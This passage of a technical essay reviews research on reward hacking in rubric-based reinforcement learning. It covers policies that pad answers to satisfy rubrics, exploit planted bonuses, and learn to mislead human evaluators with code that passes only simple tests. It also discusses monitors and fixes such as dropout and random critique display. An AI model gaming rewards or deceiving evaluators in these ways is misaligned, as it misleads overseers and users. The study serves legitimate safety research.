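| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training |
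|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, while less than 9% rewarded the absence of errors or other unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

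During training, the share of criteria about presence that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about absence fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When the criteria are weighted by their importance in the rubric, the gain added about 13 percentage points of reward and the loss subtracted less than 0.2. The largest gain was on criteria about disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, where the share satisfied rose from 26% to 60%.

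So a policy can neglect a penalty even when the list includes it. Some of the rubrics did penalize fabricated facts, but a policy could easily make up for the loss by adding more content. Similarly, a flaw with a display probability of 6% has a small expected penalty compared with what the policy can gain elsewhere.

### How convincing is the rubric result?

Part of the preference for the original model may come from the panel's instructions. When the panel judged without the rubric, its prompt included an instruction to score an answer that lists many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That may be a sensible way to judge medical answers, but it puts a model that has learned to write long answers at a disadvantage.

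The fall in factual correctness also doesn't mean that a larger share of the model's claims became false, because the correctness scale counts errors. An answer with one or two false claims gets a 5, and one with five or more gets a 1, however many correct claims it makes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt from different stages of training. Answers that met more of the criteria about presence tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). Extra true claims don't protect someone who acts on a false medical claim, but a reader who wants thorough answers might still prefer the trained model.

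The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns the absence of problems. The overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points there, compared with 1.02 on the researchers' own prompts. This is consistent with more balanced rubrics doing less damage, but it isn't a test of that idea, because the policy had trained on the unbalanced rubrics in both cases and its answers lengthened less on HealthBench prompts.

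Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational, because they didn't change the balance of the rubrics and train again. They ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. All the judges are models and may share blind spots, although the panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other in comparable studies.

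The researchers also propose a warning sign for reward hacking that needs no outside judge. It measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it probably wouldn't reveal that the rubric is incomplete. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking around when the panel's scores peaked. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original medical answers when it judged without the rubric.

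*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to an experiment in which the list itself changes. In one of its examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. In the paper's system, one model writes bad answers that satisfy the current rubric, and another revises the rubric until those answers lose marks. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

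The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Yang and colleagues also used them to train three models and got the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of writing rubrics. This is better evidence that the content of the list affects the trained model, but the repairs also made vague criteria more precise, so completeness may not explain all of the improvement.

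### Training with a planted bias

If the reward contains a loophole, how quickly does a policy find it? Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built loopholes on purpose so that they could watch. One judge scored each answer against a rubric in the normal way. A second checked for an irrelevant feature, and the policy received

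*normal score + 0.5 if the feature was present*

The features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. Wang and colleagues tried each one on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. The policy, a four-billion-parameter model, exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time.

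The table gives the training step at which exploitation became clear. The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Feature | Task | Odds ratio | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
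| Fixed format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The policy generally found a loophole sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that training then reinforces the feature along with the useful behavior. When the feature mostly accompanied bad answers, the policy still found the loophole but took much longer. This relationship held with smaller and larger bonuses.

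Exploiting a bias sometimes made the model worse than it was before training and sometimes only reduced its improvement. On an instruction-following benchmark, training without a bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3, while the three runs with an exploited bias fell to between 23.7 and 27.3. On health questions, training without a bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. The run with self-praise fell to 36.1, but the other two improved slightly, to 43.2 and 44.4.

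A count cap can create a similar bonus for decoy flaws, such as the wordiness that raised the dosing guide's rating. These experiments suggest that a policy could find it by trial and error. Decoy flaws probably accompany careless answers, so they may be more like self-praise, which the policy found late. The incentive is also weaker than in the experiment, because a decoy helps only when it displaces a worse flaw, while the planted bonus was available for every answer.

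An invented citation might be found sooner. It looks like a real citation, and answers with citations may already be better than average.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the start of reward hacking. It can read the answers and their total scores, but not the separate scores from the two judges. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step in isolation, missed three cases. The agent compares early and late answers to find a habit that has spread. It could therefore detect a policy that starts to invent citations, but not one that gets units wrong throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also looks for changes during training, by having a stronger judge regrade the answers every 20 steps.

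### Two tests out of thirty-four

In an earlier experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model on programming problems that had 34 tests each on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, but during training the model earned the reward if its program passed the two simplest.

The reward used two tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and didn't try complicated inputs. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

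Wen and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers. One reward model for this task was trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers. To measure the results, they gave people three minutes to judge each answer about a passage and ten minutes to judge each program.

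| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Incorrect answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Passages, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

After training, people approved more of the model's answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that people look for first. One incorrect program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58% of the full set and its error was easy to find.

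Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true measure of correctness, which for programs means passing every test. Those models gave more correct answers, and their incorrect answers fooled people far less often. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to comparing an incomplete list with a complete one.

The results may not be reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking, and may account for a significant part of the findings. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the error rates in the table are a poor guide to how large the effect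 would be in a sound experiment.

### How much carries over to ranked critiques?

A rubric is more like a score threshold than a count cap. Its author fixes the criteria before the policy writes anything, so a flaw the rubric omits is not penalized, however good the rest of the answer is. The experiments with rubrics are therefore most relevant to thresholds. They support the prediction that a policy will neglect a quality that competes with what the list rewards.

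They are much less informative about caps. The judge scores every item in a rubric, so satisfying one criterion never reveals another. So neither the replacement rule nor the hope that hidden flaws will surface has been tested in training.

Human raters also differ from the judge in that they may notice problems the rubric omits. The judge applies only the listed criteria, so its *u* is zero for everything else.

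That helps only if raters notice most of them. Suppose an extra paragraph satisfies something on the list, worth 1 point, but has a 40% chance of containing an error that does 3 points of harm. On average, it makes the answer 0.2 points worse. A judge that considers only the list gives it the full point. Raters who find 27% of such errors, as unaided labelers did with the planted flaws in summaries, would still give it about 0.7 points on average. They would have to find 83% of the errors before the paragraph stopped raising the average rating.

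Training on critiques may not produce the same tendency toward longer answers. Most of the rubric weight in the medical experiment rewarded added content, while a critique takes points away for a flaw, so a policy could respond to critiques by writing shorter answers with less to criticize. But most of the model-written critiques that Saunders and colleagues' labelers used were about omissions from a summary, and training on those would favor longer answers. The code critic in McAleese and colleagues had to attach each comment to an existing passage, which makes omissions harder to report. Whether answers get longer or shorter may therefore depend on the format of the critiques and on which kinds rank highest.

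In the rubric experiments, the judge graded each new answer during training, so the results don't include the errors of a reward model trained on outdated ratings.

AI judges would make a version of the missing experiment much cheaper. A critic could list the flaws in every answer, and four separate runs could show the judge the top one, three, ten or all of them, with everything else held constant. Each of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs took about a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, so four would take about 96 processor-days, plus the compute for the critic and the judge. The runs would show whether a policy learns to keep nitpicks in its answers and whether the judge starts to see previously hidden flaws as the policy improves, although measuring how much human raters correct for a short list would still require human raters.

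## Can a different selection of critiques restore the missing penalty?

A flaw loses its whole penalty when its critique falls below the cutoff every time. Developers could prevent this by choosing some of the displayed critiques at random. In the dosing guide with five flaws, suppose raters always see the top two critiques, about the heading and the citation, and software draws the third at random from the other three. On average, one rater in three will see the critique about the wrong unit, and another one in three will see the critique about the edge case.

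The average penalty rises from 1.0 to 0.2 + 0.5 + (0.3 + 3 + 2) / 3, or about 2.47, still far below the true harm of 6.0. The table shows how much the average rating changes when the policy fixes a single flaw. The last column corrects for each critique's chance of appearing.

| Flaw the policy fixes | Fixed top three | Random third slot | Random third slot, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt heading | −2.8 | −0.83 | +0.2 |
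| Missing citation | −2.5 | −0.53 | +0.5 |
| Wordiness | −2.7 | −0.73 | +0.3 |
| Wrong unit | 0 | +0.62 | +3.0 |
| Unhandled edge case | 0 | +0.12 | +2.0 |

Fixing the wrong unit now raises the rating by 0.62 points, whereas before it had no effect. Fixing the wordiness still lowers the rating, because it removes a mild critique from the draw for the third slot. Each of the two serious flaws then fills that slot half the time instead of a third of the time.

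### Dividing by the chance of display

A developer who knows each critique's probability of appearing can correct for it by dividing the critique's penalty by that probability. The heading and the citation always appear, so their penalties stay the same. Whichever critique fills the third slot had a one-in-three chance of appearing, so its penalty is tripled. The three possible displays then give penalties of 1.6, 9.7 and 6.7, which average exactly 6.0.

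In general, the estimate of an answer's total harm is the sum of *vᵢ / dᵢ* over the displayed critiques. The critique of flaw *i* appears with probability *dᵢ* and then adds *vᵢ / dᵢ* to the sum, so on average it contributes *vᵢ*. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced this estimator in 1952 for surveys in which some members of the population are more likely than others to be sampled.

The correction makes single ratings very noisy. The three totals for the dosing guide have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points, more than the harm done by its worst flaw. Suppose one rater scores the guide and another scores a copy without the edge case. The better copy scores higher in four of the six equally likely combinations of displays, ties in one and loses in one. The noise grows quickly as the tail gets longer, because each flaw in it is shown less often. A flaw with harm *v* and display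 probability *d* contributes a standard deviation of *v* × √((1 − *d*) / *d*). For the wrong unit, that is 4.2 points at a one-in-three chance of display and 13 points at one in twenty. A reward model averages over many similar answers, so no single answer needs hundreds of ratings, but the whole dataset has to be larger.

A rough guess at severity can reduce the noise. If each flaw's chance of appearing in the third slot were exactly proportional to its harm, every display would give a total of 6.0, with no noise. If the developer only guesses that a wrong unit is twice as serious as either of the other two flaws, and gives it a 50% chance and the others 25% each, the standard deviation falls from 3.3 to 2.5. Errors in the guess add noise but don't remove any flaw's penalty, whereas they can remove one when the guess decides a fixed ranking.

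The method fails for any flaw that has no chance of appearing, because no multiplier can recover a penalty that no rater gave. If developers select critiques by a score threshold, they would have to include some that fall below it.

Search engines have a similar problem when they learn from clicks, because users can't click on a result that isn't on the page. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings*, solve it in the same way. Earlier methods corrected for users paying less attention to lower positions, but based the correction only on the ranking displayed. Their method divides each click by the result's chance of being seen, averaged over every ranking the system might have displayed. They prove that the estimate is right on average as long as every relevant result has some chance of appearing.

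This was tested with simulated clicks on real search data. As with the random third slot, the ranking stayed fixed except for the last place, which went to a random result from the rest. With the correction, learning from five results per query worked about as well as learning from the full list, but took more clicks. Methods that received the same randomized clicks but ignored the randomization hardly benefited from it, and beyond a certain point more data didn't improve them. On the larger dataset, which averaged 125 documents per query, these methods matched the best result on one measure only when more than 50 documents were displayed, and they never came close on the other measure.

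### What if raters give only one score?

The correction requires a separate penalty for each critique, which an overall rating doesn't provide. A rater who sees the critiques of the heading, the citation and the wrong unit takes off 3.7 points, but the developer can't tell that 3.0 of those points are for the unit and need tripling. Tripling every deduction in full would also triple the penalties for the nitpicks and give an average of 7.4 instead of 6.0.

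One solution is to have raters grade each critique they see. The labelers in Saunders and colleagues' study already did this for many critiques, so it is feasible, though it takes more time than giving a single score.

Another option is to draw all three critiques at random, with equal chances. Each of the five then appears 60% of the time, and the developer can multiply the whole deduction by 5/3 to compensate. In the dosing guide, this is even less noisy than randomizing only the third slot, with a standard deviation of 2.3, because two slots no longer always go to nitpicks. But if the ranking usually puts serious flaws first, equal chances would discard that useful information.

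The multiplication matters here too, because without it the policy could still raise its rating by adding decoys. Raters who see three random critiques would deduct three times the average harm per flaw, which is 3.6 points in this case. Adding five trivial flaws of 0.2 points each would cut the average from 1.2 to 0.7 and the deduction to 2.1. Oosterhuis and de Rijke found that a single slot with equal chances removed the bias in their clicks without any correction, but their learner can't change how many documents a query has, while a policy can change how many flaws its answer has.

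Comparisons between two answers can't be corrected like this, because a rater's choice has no point value to multiply. Randomizing which critiques raters see still improves them. When raters compare the dosing guide with a version that has the same three nitpicks and no other flaws, they split evenly if they see only the fixed top three critiques. If the third critique shown for each answer is random, the usual formula puts the safer version's share of the votes at about 76%. But when the only difference is a corrected heading, the uncorrected original still wins about 65% of the time, down from 94% with the fixed top three.

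Weighting also magnifies mistakes. Suppose the critic writes twenty spurious critiques of a flawless answer, raters accept one in ten, and each accepted critique lowers the rating by a point. Showing three critiques lowers the rating by 0.3 points on average, but the correction raises this penalty to 2 points. The cutoff is partly meant to keep doubtful critiques away from raters, and random display shows them again. Oosterhuis and de Rijke's simulated users also clicked on a tenth of the irrelevant results they looked at, with little effect on the outcome. But a search engine only has to get the order right, and such clicks raise all irrelevant results alike, whereas false penalties in a rating add up.

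Repeated critiques cause a similar error. Suppose the tail contains two critiques of the wrong unit, one of the wordiness and one of the edge case. There is then a one-in-two chance that a critique of the unit fills the third slot. A developer who assumes a one-in-four chance for each critique would multiply the penalty for the wrong unit by four and get an average of 6 points, twice the real harm. The software has to group critiques of the same flaw before the draw.

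### Dropping criteria at random

Nobody seems to have trained a policy with randomized critiques, but *Rubric Dropout* tests a related idea by removing a random part of each prompt's rubric at every training step. The policy's reward depends only on the remaining criteria (at least three). The researchers worried that a policy would learn to satisfy general criteria, such as "well-organized", with a fixed template that works on every prompt. If no criterion counts every time, a template should earn reward less reliably.

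The training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The same criteria are dropped for all 16 answers, since otherwise an answer could score higher than the others only because the criteria it failed happened to be dropped.

Two answers rarely have the same critiques, so raters can't see the same subset for both. A developer could instead pick a category at random for each comparison, such as correctness, and show raters only the critiques in that category. The dosing guide with a corrected heading would then tie with the original on correctness and sources and beat it on presentation, so raters would no longer tend to prefer the original.

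The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The stronger judge costs about twenty times as much, so they couldn't afford to use it for training.

Without dropout, the two judges increasingly disagreed. For the largest model on HealthBench-Hard, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%. On ResearchQA, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. The table shows the stronger judge's average scores late in training (steps 400 to 600).

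| Benchmark and model size | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

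Dropout improved scores by up to 7 points on ResearchQA and 3 on HealthBench-Hard, with almost no loss of reward on the training prompts. It mostly slowed the decline, so a developer who could stop training at the best moment would have gained much less from dropping half the criteria, 0.3 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.3 on ResearchQA for the largest model. The advantage remained when the researchers continued two pairs of runs for twice as long as one pass through the data.

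The medical gains are uncertain. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run produced the largest medical gain, averaging 26.2, but the other averaged 23.1, about the same as with no dropout. The best dropout rate is also uncertain. The researchers recommend 30 to 50%, but they studied the rate in detail only for the largest medical model. Dropping 60% gave 27.7, slightly worse than dropping nothing, but 40% also did worse than either 30% or 50%, and all these differences are smaller than the gap between the two repeated runs. The results on ResearchQA are more convincing because dropout helped in all six comparisons, usually by more than in the medical tests.

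Dropping near-duplicate criteria together worked better than dropping criteria one at a time. One rubric, for a question about an elbow injury in small children, had three criteria about the injury becoming rare after a certain age. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time, so a policy that always mentions the age limit usually still earns something for it. The researchers grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped whole groups, which added 1.5 to 2.2 points on ResearchQA and 0.8 to 2.8 on HealthBench-Hard. The 2.8-point gain again comes from the medical model with repeated runs, and it becomes a 1.1-point loss if its earlier runs are compared instead.

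### Does random dropping restore an absent penalty?

The researchers' own analysis suggests that it doesn't. Let *wₖ* be the weight of criterion *k*, and *δₖ* the amount by which an answer beats its group's average on that criterion. With the full rubric, the answer's lead over the group is the sum of *wₖδₖ*. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, the lead has

- an average of *(1 − f) × Σ wₖδₖ*
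- a variance of *f(1 − f) × Σ wₖ²δₖ²*

The average is the old lead times a constant, and GRPO removes the constant when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Dropout therefore changes only the noise. (This holds before the division. The standard deviation also depends on which criteria remain, so the result is approximate for the training as a whole.)

For example, suppose one answer leads by 6 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 6 because of six criteria worth a point each. With half the criteria dropped, both lead by 3 points on average, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.2 for the second. The researchers suggest that noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion more than it slows general improvement. They describe this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

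A criterion missing from the rubric has a weight of zero, and randomly removing other criteria doesn't change that. So even a large benefit from dropout wouldn't show that randomizing can restore a penalty the policy never received. The random third slot is different because it adds critiques from outside the usual display.

Randomly dropping critiques before the cutoff would do this too. If each of the dosing guide's five critiques had a 50% chance of being dropped, and raters saw the top three of those that remained, the wrong unit would appear 44% of the time and the edge case 34%. The average penalty would be 2.5, about the same as with a random third slot, and fixing the wordiness would lower the rating by only 0.2 points. The benefit comes from the cutoff, because lower-ranked critiques can move into the top three when higher ones are dropped. The experiments don't test this effect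 because a rubric has no such cutoff.

Much of what dropout reduced was probably undeserved credit from the judge. For the largest science model at step 600, the training judge accepted about the same share of criteria with dropout (88.3%) as without it (89.5%). But with dropout, the share that it accepted and the stronger judge rejected fell from 43.4% to 34.7%. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested the same small judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion, after deleting everything that satisfied it. The judge still gave credit 82% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish this kind of problem from gaps in the rubric, and hidden critiques are more like the gaps.

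### Weighting what sets answers apart

Besides random selection, another alternative to a fixed cutoff is to give more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ. POW3R, a method for training on rubrics, does this because a criterion that every answer satisfies, or every answer fails, can't help to choose between them.

*Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R in one run, on the medical questions, and it did worse than ordinary training. The stronger judge's late score averaged 27.0, compared with 28.2, and the judges disagreed more often about credit. The researchers suspect that the criteria on which answers differ are often the ones the policy is just learning to exploit, and that giving them extra weight speeds up the exploitation. POW3R's lead author was on the team, but the run used a simplified version that recalculated the weights at every step without smoothing them. The 1.2-point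 difference is also well within the range that repeated runs can produce.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) found the opposite. Its own method, which predicts from a criterion's wording how hard it is and how well it separates answers, beat ordinary training by 1.7 points and POW3R by 0.8, which puts POW3R about 0.9 points ahead of ordinary training. These scores measure how well the trained models satisfied rubric criteria. A model can improve on this measure and still get worse on unfamiliar questions as rated by a stronger judge, so both findings may be right.

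The software could apply this idea to critiques without reweighting, by leaving out any critique that applies to both answers in a comparison. When raters compare the dosing guide with the version that has only the three nitpicks, the shared nitpicks would be hidden. Raters would see the wrong unit and the edge case for the dosing guide and no critiques of the safer version, which would get about 99% of the votes. When the only difference is a corrected heading, raters would see one critique of the original and none of the corrected copy, so the copy would win about 55% of the time, as it should.

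The software would have to recognize when two differently worded critiques describe the same flaw, and a matching error could hide a serious flaw in only one of the answers. If the answers differed in more flaws than the display can hold, the cutoff would matter again. This method would probably work best for answers to the same prompt from the same policy, which are likely to share many traits.

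### Giving each kind of flaw its own place

An average score can also rise while one part of quality declines. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, sorted the criteria in chat rubrics into five dimensions: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During ordinary training, the total score kept rising while the style score stagnated. Because the dimensions overlap, they also removed the part of each score that the others could predict. The remaining scores for style and factual reliability fell. They traced the fall in style to criteria about being concise and readable. The policy was satisfying more of the other criteria by listing redundant or irrelevant material.

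They give two causes. Some dimensions have many criteria and dominate the total, and some have none in a given rubric because each prompt's rubric covers only two to five dimensions.

For the first problem, they score each dimension separately. Within a group of answers to the same prompt, they subtract the average score on a dimension and divide by the standard deviation. They then average the results over the dimensions the rubric covers, giving each equal weight. Suppose a rubric gives content a weight of 9 and concision a weight of 1, and a prompt has three answers:

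| Answer | Content | Concision | Ordinary weighted score | Average of standardized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.73 | +0.61 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.61 |

Under the ordinary score, training favors answer A, which isn't concise at all. When each dimension counts equally, it favors B.

Xia and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three domains and compared their method with ordinary training and their own runs of rubric dropout. The table shows average scores from step 400 to step 600. GPQA Diamond is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, so its scores don't depend on a judge's opinion.

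| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Better of two dropout rates | Separate dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 79.6 | 81.8 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 53.8 | 55.5 | 55.7 |

Dropout helped on all four benchmarks, which is useful confirmation because the researchers were promoting a different method. Scoring the dimensions separately helped more than dropout on chat and science and about as much on medicine. The medical rubrics were already the most evenly balanced across dimensions, so there was less to correct. The total rubric score rose just as fast as in ordinary training, so the gain wasn't due to slower learning. Answers were also shorter, averaging about 4,500 instead of 5,200 on Arena-Hard at the end of training.

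A simpler version that gave each dimension equal weight without first standardizing the scores did worse than ordinary training, with the Arena-Hard average falling to 64.8. The researchers explain that without standardization, a dimension on which scores vary widely dominates the total, even if it has few criteria or is poorly measured. Developers who try to balance a list of critiques could make the same mistake.

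For critiques, this means reserving places on the display for different kinds of flaws. The dosing guide has two flaws of presentation (the heading and the wordiness), one of sourcing and two of correctness. If the display shows the highest-ranked critique of each kind, raters see the heading, the citation and the wrong unit, and take off 3.7 points. Fixing the unit raises the score by 1 point, because the edge case takes its place. Fixing the heading lowers the score by only 0.1, because the wordiness takes its place instead of the wrong unit. The replacement rule still applies, but only between flaws of the same kind.

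But variety alone isn't enough. The edge case stays hidden until the policy corrects the unit, while the heading has a guaranteed place. Showing the top three by harm would produce a penalty of 5.5. If developers can estimate severity at all well, they should probably use those estimates to decide how many places each kind gets, as well as the order within each kind.

Fan and Yoon combine the two considerations in a rubric that changes during training. Each criterion belongs to one of four levels of severity. After each stage, their method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average, within limits that keep a nice-to-have criterion from outweighing an essential one. It also rewords vague criteria to make them clearer. When Fan and Yoon froze both the weights and the wording, scores fell by 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 4.4 points on a test with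 dental X-rays.

They also trained a new model on the final rubric from the start. It scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the model whose rubric changed during training and 10.6 for ordinary training on the original rubric. Each score comes from a single run, but the pattern fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition that a stand-in goal should cover what currently matters most, because the emphasis that suited a late stage of training worked poorly at the beginning.

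### Adding what the list leaves out

Balancing can't help with a dimension that the rubric doesn't cover, the second problem Xia and colleagues identified. To address this, they add a separate reward model trained on people's overall preferences. They remove the part of its score that the rubric's dimensions already predict and treat the rest as one more dimension. This method averaged 79.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 67.4 for the rubric alone, 77.1 for the preference model alone, and 78.1 for adding the two.

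Most of that improvement comes from the preference model. Arena-Hard is based on comparisons between answers, which may favor a model trained on preferences, and Xia and colleagues tested the method only on chat. Still, the result supports the idea that a missing penalty has to come from outside the list. For critiques, one such source would be ratings from people who read the answer without seeing a list of critiques. Those ratings would reflect only the flaws that people notice unaided.

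A second way to fill the gaps is to look for new flaws as the policy changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counseling and creative writing with a preference-based reward model. Every five steps, a language model read 32 recent answers and looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. It could add one new penalty at a time, and a judge then subtracted half a point for each listed habit in an answer. The system removed a penalty once the habit stopped appearing in the sampled answers.

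Without the penalties, about 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Late in training, the average score on a counseling benchmark was 3.84 with the penalties and 3.39 without them. On a writing benchmark, it was 60.8 with them and 56.0 without. The best scores at any point in training were also higher with the penalties, so the method did more than prevent a decline.

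Baldo and colleagues then retrained the reward model on about 15,000 new pairs of answers that illustrated the habits they had found. The policy also exploited the new reward model, mostly in different ways. This suggests that correcting a known list of hidden flaws once, before training, won't be enough.

This approach can create a penalty where none existed, which random dropping can't do. But the system keeps a new penalty only if it finds the penalized habit in answers to at least two of 16 prompts, so it would usually miss a wrong unit that occurs in one answer in a hundred. The language model also has to recognize the flaw, just as a critic does.

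### When does an unpredictable check improve effort?

Economists have studied a version of this question about people. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's 1830 argument that civil service candidates should not know which subjects an exam would cover, so that they would have to study all of them.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding drivers to show why this isn't always right. Suppose a driver gains the equivalent of $10 from speeding on a stretch of road, and the police can patrol one stretch in ten. If the fine is $200 and the patrol's location is secret, the expected fine is $20 on every stretch, so nobody speeds. If the fine is $50, the expected fine is $5, so everyone speeds. The police would then do better to announce where they are, which at least slows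 traffic on that stretch. Lazear concludes that students who find learning hard should know exactly what a test requires.

Choosing critiques at random can fail in the same way. If a single slot rotates among twenty flaws, each flaw gets 5% of its penalty on average. When avoiding a flaw lowers the rest of the rating by more than that, training gives the policy no incentive to avoid any of the twenty, and showing the worst few every time would be better. Dividing each penalty by the flaw's chance of being shown solves this problem, because a flaw shown one time in twenty then gets twenty times the penalty when it appears.

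In the model of Ederer and colleagues, an employee divides effort between two tasks and knows which one is easier, but the employer doesn't. If the pay formula is public and linear, the employer can't get both types of employee to work on both tasks. Suppose the employer decides at random which task will count more and doesn't reveal the result until the work is done. An employee who dislikes risk will then put effort into both tasks as insurance, but will want higher pay to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy is worse than a public formula if the employee doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks.

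Training on average reward doesn't make a policy averse to risk in this way. A cautious person would choose a habit that always loses 1 point over one that loses 10 points one time in ten, but training treats the two alike. The possibility of a check doesn't change the policy's behavior either. Its behavior changes only after some of its answers have lost points, and only according to the average loss. (A model with information about how developers would check its answers might respond to that possibility as a person would, but none of the experiments with rubrics test this.) Random display can therefore improve a policy only by raising a flaw's average penalty, either by showing the flaw more often or by giving it more weight when it appears.

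The training algorithm can also cancel that extra weight. Suppose an AI judge applies weighted penalties directly, and one answer in a group of 16 loses points for a rare critique while the others all score the same. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, that answer ends up 3.9 standard deviations below the average whether it lost 3 points or 60, so the correction has no effect. Developers can avoid this by first training a reward model on the weighted scores, so that the noise averages out, or by skipping the division, as Baldo and colleagues did.

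## What can tail audits and full reviews catch?

Displaying critiques at random can restore the penalty for a hidden flaw, but only if the critic has described that flaw. Developers still won't know how much harm the old display was hiding, but they can find out with two kinds of check. In a tail audit, people judge a random sample of the critiques that the cutoff hid. In a full review, someone independently searches a whole answer for flaws, then compares the findings with everything the critic wrote, displayed or not.

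A tail audit takes less work than a full review, because the auditor only has to confirm or reject a written claim. But it can't find a flaw the critic never mentioned, and *CodeReviewBench* showed that critics leave out many flaws. If a critic never notices wrong units in the dosing guides, only a full review can find the error.

### Sampling the hidden critiques

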